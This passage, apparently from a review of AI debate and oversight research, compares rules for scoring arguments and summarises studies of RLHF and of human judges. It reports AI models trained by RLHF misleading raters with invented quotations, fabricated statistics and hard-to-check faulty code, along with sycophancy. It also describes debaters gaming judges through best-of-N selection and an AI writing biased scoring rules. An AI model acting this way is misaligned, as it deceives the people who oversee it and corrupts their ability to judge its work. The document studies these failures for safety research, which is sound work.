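- Graduates in these subjects do earn more.
- Many of the best-paid jobs require quantitative skills.
- The degrees signal intelligence to employers.
- Quantitative work gives students more practice at testing their beliefs.
- Conventional wisdom supports the claim.
- His contrarian friends have never disputed it.

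Each of the six arguments has a reasonable counterargument. If every counterargument has an independent 50% chance of succeeding, all six succeed only about 1.5% of the time. Sinick allows for some overlap and ends up about 90% confident in the conclusion.

The 1.5% figure isn't the probability that the claim is false, because an argument that survives its counterargument may still give only weak support. It is better to multiply odds. Starting from even odds, six independent arguments that each multiply the odds by 1.5 give a probability of 92%, which happens to be close to Sinick's estimate. But he concedes that conventional wisdom probably comes from the earnings figures, and his friends' silence is mainly evidence that conventional wisdom is sound. If those three arguments count as one, the result falls to 84%. One commenter thought that the argument about well-paid jobs also overlapped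 with the earnings figures, which would lower it to 77%.

Sinick thought hidden dependence was probably the most serious problem with his approach. In his example, an investor likes a startup because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the plan looks good and impressive people are joining, but a bubble could explain all four.

Other critics pointed out that people can easily think of weak arguments for whatever they already believe, and that someone surrounded by supporters of a view will hear many weak arguments for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the opening post of *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, had likewise concluded that one strong argument beats many weak ones.

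The case for Sinick's view is that strong arguments are often weaker than they look, at least outside mathematics and the hard sciences. Suppose the argument worth 20 has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that makes it worthless. A judge who starts at even odds should then be about 86% confident instead of 95%, which makes the argument worth about 6. Five independent weak arguments would outweigh it. Someone in the discussion gave the age of the Earth as an example. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, while geologists had several rougher reasons to think it was older. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's physics looked much more rigorous than the geologists' reasons, but he had left out the movement of heat inside the Earth.

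Sinick accepted most of the objections and recommended using both approaches together. This makes sense for someone who can search for arguments on both sides. A debate judge sees only what the debaters choose to present, so the case for the maximum rule is better there. As another commenter argued, if weak arguments are available for any position and strong ones are rare, a debater who has a strong argument will use it. As in Heckett's model, the number of weak arguments is evidence only if the other side couldn't have produced as many.

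### The best of many noisy scores

The maximum rule's main weakness is that judges make mistakes when scoring arguments. Suppose the judge's score for an argument is its true quality plus a random error from a standard normal distribution. The errors average 0, and about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The honest side submits one good argument with a true quality of 1.5, and the dishonest side submits only worthless arguments, each with a true quality of 0.

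| Worthless arguments submitted | Average score of the best one | Chance that it beats the good argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 30% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 59% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82% |

With 16 attempts, the dishonest side wins more often than not, even though none of its arguments has any value. Its best score is high because it comes from the argument the judge overrates most.

Scoring a side by its strongest argument is meant to make weak arguments harmless, but it gives both sides a reason to submit as many as they can, because another argument can never lower a side's score. If the honest side pads its case too, adding 15 worthless arguments to its good one, the dishonest side's chance of winning falls from 59% to 36%. But the judge then has to read 32 arguments, and still makes far more mistakes than when each side submitted only one.

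The simplest fix is to limit how many arguments each side may submit. Word limits on critics do something similar. A limit also helps with a problem described in Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma*. An ideal reasoner will suspect that a person who stops arguing has run out of arguments, so each side has a reason to continue for as long as the other might. If everyone must stop after three arguments, stopping there is not evidence that a side has run out.

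Another fix is to score each side's top-scoring argument again. If the error in the second score is independent of the first, a worthless argument that was overrated the first time averages 0 the second time, and the dishonest side's chance of winning returns to 14% however many arguments it submitted. But some errors repeat, since a judge who is impressed by tables of statistics will probably be impressed again on a second reading. If half the variance of the errors persists, the best of 16 worthless arguments still averages 0.88 on rescoring, and the best of 1,000 averages 1.62, more than the good argument's 1.5. It would be safer to have a second judge with different weaknesses do the rescoring.

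A limit on submissions also does little against a debater who can predict the judge. An AI debater could write 1,000 arguments privately, estimate how the judge would score each one, and submit only the best, which is a form of best-of-N sampling. The judge sees one argument, but the better the debater can predict the judge's errors, the closer the result is to having the judge score all 1,000 and keeping the highest. Rescoring the argument with a judge whom the debater can't predict would help.

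These problems are much smaller if the judge can check arguments accurately. With errors a tenth as large, the highest-scoring of 16 worthless arguments averages 0.18 and almost never outscores a good one. Scoring a program by the most serious criticism of it therefore works well if each critic has to supply an input and the judge runs the program on it. It works badly if critics write essays about whether the program's design is sound, because a correct program that attracts enough essays will eventually receive one that the judge finds alarming.

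### Losing on a single flaw

The original debate design comes closer to scoring a side by its *weakest* argument. According to Irving and colleagues, a debater with several arguments can lose if the opponent exposes a flaw in one of them. In competitive debate, by contrast, judges penalise debaters for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. The one-flaw rule lets an AI debater ignore nineteen weak objections and refute the twentieth, so the whole dispute can follow one line of argument.

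This rule discourages padding. If each argument has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the opponent can expose, a debater who offers one argument has a 95% chance of avoiding such a flaw, while one who offers ten has only a 60% chance. Ben should drop his remark about variable names if he thinks it might be misleading.

Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges will find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one less convincing point, and Alice shows that the less convincing one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the emotional one. They therefore think judges may need explicit instructions. They also suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent has exposed, even if the result doesn't answer the original question. A debater with the right answer could then lose for defending it badly. This may be acceptable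 in training, where the aim is to teach good behaviour, but it is a poor way to find out which answer is right.

Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, which would protect answers that rest on many small pieces of evidence. An honest debater with the ten arguments from the earlier example would claim that each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and could then lose the debate over one of them only if it multiplied the odds by less than that.

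Stating confidence point by point doesn't show how much the arguments overlap, though. Ten arguments that rest on one premise can each be accurately rated at 1.5, but a judge who multiplies the ratings will overstate their combined worth as 58. Debaters should therefore also have to say how much their arguments are worth together, so that the opponent can challenge that number. The estimator in prover-estimator debate has to do something like this, because it must say how the subclaims depend on one another.

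Abram Demski raised a more basic doubt about whether any simple instruction to the judge would reward the right behaviour. He considered judges who can add only two numbers at a time and must supervise debates about the sum of a long list. A good debater would let the opponent repeatedly halve the disputed part of the list, as in the prime-counting game, until the judge could check a single addition. Demski thought several natural instructions would fail to teach debaters to do this.

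- If the judge picks the answer that seems more likely to be true, exposing a false statement may not win the debate. The opponent has made a mistake, but the judge still has no reason to believe the other total. Early in training, when both debaters make many mistakes, this would happen constantly.
- If a statement counts as true until somebody refutes it, the debater who speaks last has a large advantage.
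- If the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, the safest strategy is to announce a total and refuse to explain it. Every further statement is another chance to lose.

Paul Christiano replied that the judge should assume that each unchallenged statement could survive a challenge in the remaining turns. Debaters would then have a reason to explain themselves, since one who justifies an answer would beat one who doesn't. Christiano also said that the exact wording of the instructions wasn't the main obstacle in practice. Demski was still unsure what the complete instruction was.

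His example of the silent debater shows that the one-flaw rule gives debaters a reason to avoid bad arguments but no reason to offer good ones. The maximum rule does the reverse. A judge could combine the two rules by scoring each side on its best argument but making a side lose if any of its claims is exposed as false. Debaters would then have to support their answers, and they would risk losing with each false or misleading argument. They could still add true but irrelevant remarks, so the combined rule would also need a limit on submissions.

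### Restating an argument before judging it

Scoring a side by its best argument could be unfair if the debater expresses that argument badly. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that a weak argument may be a rough version of a stronger one, so a reader should try to develop it before rejecting it. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends that a language model steelman a plan before criticising it, so that the model evaluates the plan itself and not its typos or weak phrasing. A model that restates the plan badly may also find faults that the plan doesn't have.

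Improving an argument may turn it into a different argument. Suppose a debater says that a program handles every input because it passed ten tests. An assistant could strengthen this by adding that the tests included an empty list and the longest list that fits in memory, but the debater never said that and it may be false. The assistant could instead say that the tests show the program usually works on short lists. That argument is stronger because its conclusion is more modest, but it no longer answers whether the program handles every input.

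When Sinick asked a critic to steelman his argument, others in the discussion of his post pointed out that he was asking for charity, which means interpreting what somebody says in the most reasonable way they could have intended. Steelmanning goes further and repairs the argument. One commenter objected that readers shouldn't have to search for the nearest good argument whenever an author makes a bad one. The same objection applies with more force to training. If an assistant always repairs a debater's arguments before the judge scores them, a vague hint earns the same reward as a careful argument, and the debater has little reason to write the careful one.

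*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* offers a partial solution, which is to ask in the prompt for the strongest version of the argument that the plan's own text supports, with any repairs in a separate list. A debate judge could then score the argument without the repairs. *Strawmen, steelmen, and mithrilmen* describes another mistake, named after the super-strong metal in *The Lord of the Rings*. To "mithrilman" an argument is to treat it as much stronger than it is and accept it without understanding the reasons for it. A judge would do this by assuming that a capable AI must have a good reason for a puzzling claim.

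The restater also has to be capable and impartial. Judges who could repair technical arguments themselves would have less need for debaters, so an AI assistant will probably do the restating. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. If the same is true of restating arguments, an assistant that restates both sides will do more to strengthen the side it already agrees with. This would improve the verdicts when the assistant is right, but much of the improvement would come from the assistant's opinion, which the judge could have asked for directly. When the assistant is wrong, the debate would be less able to correct it.

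Letting each debater reject the restatement of its own argument would prevent the assistant from weakening the argument on purpose. This wouldn't prevent flattering restatements, so the opponent would need to be able to compare them with the original.

### Weak and strong attacks in formal argumentation theory

Logicians and computer scientists have studied the choice between quantity and quality of arguments more abstractly. In formal argumentation theory, they represent a set of arguments as a network in which some arguments attack others. A "semantics" is a rule for deciding from the network which arguments to accept, or how to rank them.

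In the most widely used approach, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, one acceptable attacker is enough to defeat an argument, and further attackers make no difference. This resembles the one-flaw rule. In *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim propose rules under which an attack weakens an argument without defeating it, and the number of attackers matters a great deal. In *Evaluation of Arguments from Support Relations*, they consider networks in which arguments support rather than attack one another, and each argument starts with a basic strength.

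The disagreement about weak arguments is here a choice between three principles. Of two arguments, *quality precedence* ranks lower the one with the strongest attacker, and *cardinality precedence* ranks lower the one with more attackers. Under *compensation*, enough weak attacks can equal one strong attack. *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, by Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, describes the degree of compensation with two parameters: how weak the attacks are and how many of them it takes to offset a strong one.

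Three simple formulas show the difference. Suppose two answers each start with a strength of 1. Answer A faces one strong criticism (0.9), and answer B faces three weak ones (0.3 each). Each formula divides 1 by a number that grows with the criticism.

| Divide 1 by | Answer A | Answer B | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + strongest criticism | 0.53 | 0.77 | Quality precedence |
| 1 + sum of criticisms | 0.53 | 0.53 | Compensation |
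| 1 + number of criticisms + their average strength | 0.34 | 0.23 | Cardinality precedence |

B wins under the first formula, A and B tie under the second, and A wins under the third. No formula can satisfy more than one of the three principles, because they require different results in cases like this one. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2016) also warns that some of the properties researchers have proposed are incompatible. Scoring an answer by the best criticism of it means adopting quality precedence, which is an unusual choice among ranking methods. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) lists none of the methods it compares as satisfying quality precedence, while two of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's methods satisfy cardinality precedence.

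Quality precedence isn't necessarily a mistake, because the theory shows what follows from each principle, not which ranking most often matches the truth. For independent evidence, the Bayesian calculation allows compensation: eight arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each outweigh one with a ratio of 20. For arguments that share a premise, it comes much closer to quality precedence. Some later semantics adjust for overlap between arguments, which is more useful than choosing one principle for every debate.

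### Checking whether opposite conclusions can both score well

A superintelligent AI might be able to write a high-scoring argument for almost anything. Tor Økland Barstad, a writer on AI alignment, therefore proposes testing the scoring rule before trusting a high score. People would ask the AI to argue as well as it can for a claim, and then just as hard for the opposite claim. If both arguments get high scores, the scoring rule is unreliable. Barstad calls this freedom to support contradictory conclusions "wiggle room".

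He proposes to reduce wiggle room by restricting the form of arguments. An AI would have to write its case as an *argument network* of small steps, each with its own assumptions and conclusion. A step might apply one rule of logic or describe what one piece of code does. Reviewers would judge each step without needing to know what the whole network is meant to prove, so they would have less opportunity to favour the conclusion they like. In practice, other AI systems would predict the reviewers' answers, since a network could contain far too many steps for people to read. The scoring rule could also give zero to any network with a step that doesn't fit one of a short list of approved templates.

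This is stricter than the maximum rule. A side would still present its best argument, but one bad step would invalidate it, and its score would count only if no argument for the opposite conclusion could score about as high. This comparison would also expose the problem with noisy scores. If the judge asks for 16 arguments on each side and the best on each side scores about 1.8, a score of 1.8 is not evidence that a conclusion is true.

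Barstad would also have AI systems compete to write the scoring rules. An AI could cheat by writing a rule that gives high scores to the conclusions it prefers, and such a rule would have no wiggle room. To make this cheating harder, the people in charge would limit the length of the rule's code, restrict the questions it can include about each step, and exclude the network's conclusion from its input.

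John Wentworth objected that a scoring rule that doesn't reward contradictory conclusions can still fail to reward the truth. He also asked why restrictions designed by people should help if those people don't really understand what they are doing, and how they could tell whether an AI had described human weaknesses accurately.

Barstad agreed that low wiggle room is necessary but not sufficient. He replied that a general rule for spotting good reasoning should be simpler than a rule that is wrong about only a few chosen conclusions, just as an ordinary watertight bowl is easier to make than one that holds water except on Sunday afternoons. He would also look for pairs of approved scoring rules that support opposite conclusions, and check predictions that people can easily test.

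Scoring a side by its strongest argument is a reasonable reply to the worry that an AI will plant a few deliberate exceptions. It works less well against mistakes that all the reviewers share, because these can make a wrong rule simple and consistent. Suppose every reviewer believes that adding two positive integers on a computer always gives the correct sum. They would approve each step of a proof that the faulty binary search works, and reject a counterargument's claim that the sum can overflow. The proof would score high and the counterargument low, so the test would find no contradiction. Running the program on a long enough list would expose the error, but many of the claims people most want help with cannot be tested this way.

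The proposal also depends on accurate predictions of human judgements, and Barstad intends it for future systems with superhuman abilities. He suggests low wiggle room may be possible in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere, since it may require excluding ambiguous terms. Sinick's six arguments about earnings would probably not fit such a network, because none of them follows step by step from premises that every reviewer would accept.

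## Human preference ratings of model outputs

Barstad's proposal relies on AI systems that predict how human reviewers would judge each step of an argument. RLHF already trains models on predicted human judgements, but those judgements are of whole answers, and no opponent points out the flaws. The results of RLHF are therefore useful evidence about whether weak arguments win when nobody rebuts them.

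### From a rating to a reward

A rater typically sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and developers fit the reward model to many such choices. If it gives answers A and B the rewards a and b, then

probability that raters prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)).

If raters prefer A to B 59% of the time, for example, A's reward is higher by about 0.36. When developers train the main model on these rewards, they usually add a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^((a − b) ÷ β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty. If β is 0.1, a model that gave both kinds of answer equally often before training will give A about 97% of the time afterward. Raters who only slightly favour confident answers can therefore produce a model that is nearly always confident. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*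 (2026) analyses how preference data can skew the reward and change a model's behaviour in this way.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what developers want (a correct answer), what a hurried person approves, and the automatic reward that imitates this person during training. If a weak argument fools only the automatic reward, people can still reject the output when they read it. It does more harm if it fools them too. In both cases, nobody gains by exposing the argument. In a debate about the faulty binary search, the opponent would have a reason to point out the overflow, but a rater comparing two faulty programs has to find it alone.

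### Wrong answers that people accepted

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run the program and write their own tests.

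One of the two rewards for the questions imitated people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34.

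| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. In the first row, raters judging the trained model did worse than chance. Those raters used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so neither group was trying less hard.

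Before training, the model often defended wrong answers badly, in one case arguing for answer A and then for answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. When asked about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. One faulty program by the trained model passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find because the code was easier to read.

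Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that mistakes in the training setup may explain much of this. The software cut each story to under 500 tokens, which left too little text to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer, and the reward models had no way to identify one, the model could only increase its reward by sounding more convincing.

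Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories and a newer model. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two versions. The programming result looks less vulnerable to such cuts, because the software shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. But the software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that confused the raters.

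Wen's team replied that a person with only a few minutes can't check a long article either, so a reward model that hasn't read it is realistic. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but developers would normally let the model being trained read the article. The experiment shows what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People accepted more wrong answers in that situation, which could also arise with very hard questions. But the experiment doesn't give a good estimate of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

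*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a top rating to over 80%. On one set of tests, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common. This fits the worry about weak arguments, but it doesn't establish that the rhetoric caused the higher ratings.

### What raters reward besides correctness

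*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people tend to prefer longer answers and that RLHF greatly magnifies this preference. In 2025 work it cites, two methods of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer, because some long answers contain useful information. It also warns that a model no longer rewarded for padding its answers may become more flattering or more confident instead. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters approve flawed answers that sound assertive.

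Inattention may explain some of this. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, suggests that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the opening of an answer can influence raters too much. It says preferences for length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than a preference for agreement, which raters' instructions often don't address.

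Agreement with the user is hard to study because the user is sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to assess both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labels in 92% of 299 test cases. The team applied it to three datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers playing the part of users, Chatbot Arena from people voting on replies to their own requests, and Community Alignment from raters in five countries.

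| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap between the first and last columns was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Raters therefore don't always reward flattery, and the results seem to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. But a 59% preference is large enough to shift a model's behaviour substantially if the reward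 model learns it as a preference for agreement instead of accuracy.

Reward models can also exaggerate people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to users' questions, for example by adding jargon or making them vaguer, and compared people's choices with those of reward models. The reward models favored vagueness and jargon far more than people did. They also overvalued length and flattery, and matched people's preferences most closely on structured formatting. So when RLHF produces vague or padded answers, the raters may not have liked such answers much.

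Some raters may also have no stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Random careless answers would mostly cancel out with enough raters, but the inconsistent raters' answers leaned in particular directions. However, these raters were judging harm, and may be more consistent when judging whether an argument is good.

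### More claims, whether or not they are true

Ratings measure which answers people prefer, but not how far an argument changes their minds. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute measured persuasion in two large projects. In the first, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with language models that argued for political positions. The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more factual claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

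Making more claims often meant making less accurate ones. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, and an automated fact-checker rated 62% of them accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were rated accurate. The information strategy therefore produced more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones, roughly 16 and 10 per conversation compared with at most 8 and 2.

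Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn. For open models, this best-of-N selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the procedure didn't require false claims. Explicitly telling a model to fabricate information led to more inaccurate claims but didn't significantly change its persuasiveness. The falsehoods therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the models were persuasive.

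The second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and prepared for an average of eight paid hours, but the AI models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

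The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and they lost their advantage over the debaters, who had by then been coached. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

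These results suggest that weak arguments can be a problem even when they are no more persuasive than strong ones. If listeners give true and false claims equal credit, a model rewarded for persuasion still has a reason to invent claims, because true, relevant ones take work to find and eventually run out.

The studies don't establish how weak the arguments were, because they counted and checked factual claims without measuring how well each claim supported the conclusion. A true claim may be irrelevant, and an argument can still be good if one of its numbers is wrong. Political positions also have no known correct answers, so nobody can say whether people moved towards the truth. Limiting the AI changed the length and speed of its replies and the number of claims in them all at once, so it's hard to be sure which of these mattered.

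There are several possible reasons why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little support, as in the earlier calculation with independent arguments. Listeners may respond mainly to the argument they like best, in which case more claims give the persuader more chances to find one they like, as extra submissions do under the maximum rule. Or they may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students seemed to.

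In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring for politics but matters less for training, because raters usually give their verdict right after reading. The conversations also had no opponent. An equally fast opponent could have challenged the false claims, but with 37 claims in a conversation, it would have had to choose which to dispute.

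### Giving raters a critic

Another approach is to help raters find flaws before they decide. In an experiment at OpenAI by Saunders and colleagues (2022), AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using CriticGPT, a critic model trained with RLHF.

To create the training data, contractors put subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them. They then rated several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew about at least one serious bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. Without this knowledge, they might have rewarded critiques for merely sounding expert, which is the weakness the training was meant to fix.

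CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had marked as flawless.

Longer critiques tended to catch more real problems, but they also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues compare a critique that describes a serious bug correctly but includes a false claim with one that makes two minor, accurate complaints. The maximum rule would favour the critique with the serious bug, and losing on a single flaw would favour the one with the minor complaints. The researchers had contractors rate coverage and invented problems separately. They also gave CriticGPT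 an adjustable preference for length. It generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + (length modifier × number of passages criticised).

Suppose one critique covers a single passage and scores 2.0, while another covers four and scores 1.1. With a length modifier of 0.2, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 2.2 to 1.9. With 0.4, the longer one ranks higher, at 2.7 to 2.4. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how much time raters have for false alarms.

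People can remove some of a model's weak criticisms. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and occasionally added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than critiques people wrote alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented ones.

However, both main test sets consisted of programs with known bugs, while many real answers have no serious fault. Suppose 10% of programs are faulty, and a critic reports a serious bug in 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. Only 31% of the programs it flags would then be faulty. A rater who trusted every report would reject many sound programs, and a rater who grew tired of false alarms might ignore correct reports. In a debate, the author of a sound program could answer the criticism, but a critic working alone has no opponent.

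It is also unclear how well critics would perform on the kind of answers that misled Wen and colleagues' raters. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though they credit Saunders and colleagues with doing so.

### Does debate have the same fault?

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues that RLHF and debate both encourage claims that people find convincing and agreeable, whether or not they are true. RLHF teaches a model to do whatever gets approval, even if that means deceiving the rater, and he thinks exploiting the judge is the aim of debate from the start. This matters mainly because people make systematic mistakes, which he thinks recent politics makes obvious. He says a method that works only if people become rational is not a solution. He also objects to keeping a reward that encourages deception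 and then treating deception as a separate problem.

A supporter of argument networks like Barstad's asked what could replace human judgement as the standard. Steiner wanted AI systems to treat arguments more like drafts, so they could offer one argument for a conclusion and another against it. The supporter replied that this makes sense for arguments that only shift someone's opinion a little, but that both sides shouldn't be able to offer something close to a proof. That distinction seems right, though few disputed questions outside mathematics and software allow proofs of that kind.

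Another commenter expected developers to notice and fix an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as they fix other faults, and worried more about an AI taking control of its own reward. Steiner agreed that rewarding agreeable claims probably wouldn't kill everyone, but he wanted a reward that favours the best actions. Developers also might not notice the problem. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers can be fooled just like raters. Some failures are visible without judging any arguments. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious of the question-answering setup because the models they trained chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

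As Steiner says, both methods reward whatever wins the judge over, but in debate one side can win by showing the judge why the other side's argument is weak. Nobody in Wen and colleagues' experiment or the persuasion studies had that role. The invented statistics about open-access journals might not have lasted long against an opponent who pointed out that the passage didn't contain them. An opponent would be less useful if the judge couldn't follow the explanation. Somebody in the discussion asked how a person who had never managed to learn calculus could judge a debate about the Poincaré conjecture, a difficult problem in topology, and the reply only pointed to Barnes and Christiano's work on obfuscated arguments.

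## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Several research teams have asked people to judge debates between two sides. They used questions with known answers so they could check whether the judges reached the right answer, not just whether they had changed their minds.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In the first experiments, debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Parrish and colleagues published these results in two papers in 2022, one on single-turn debates and one on two-turn debates.

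A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates about science-fiction stories. They chose questions that most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everybody had answered correctly with unlimited time. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. Prior knowledge can't explain this, because in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

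Verified quotes probably helped the judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotes, so the judge knew that they appeared in the story. A dishonest debater could still assert anything, but could not invent a passage, and had to search the story for a real sentence that seemed to support a false answer. Michael and colleagues mention that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so they withheld each speech until both were ready to keep the delay from revealing who was dishonest. This contradicts the usual complaint that bad arguments take less work, although they don't report how large the difference was.

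Verified quotes also make refutation easier. Suppose a debater quotes a captain's words "I never trusted him" to show that she suspects her pilot. If the sentence continues "until he saved my life", the opponent only has to quote the rest. Without verification, the first debater could accuse the opponent of making up the rest, and the judge would have no way to tell who was right.

A debater can still mislead with real quotes by choosing them selectively, since each round reveals at most 1.8% of the story. In consultancies with human consultants, 52% of the judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but only if they notice it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge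 had stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters could not correct the judge's final reasoning.

Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of these omissions, and more skilled consultants to hide evidence better. When they used GPT-4 instead of human debaters, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have argued or deceived well enough for having an opponent to matter. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that newer models persuade people better than champion debaters do.

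### Judges who begin with an opinion

Judges who have never seen the story have no existing opinion about it to change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) therefore used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who were sceptical. Debate also did better than consultancy in this study.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar subjects. They took ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and the discovery of planets outside the solar system, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. They recruited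 507 human judges online, and each judge read only one debate or took part in only one consultancy.

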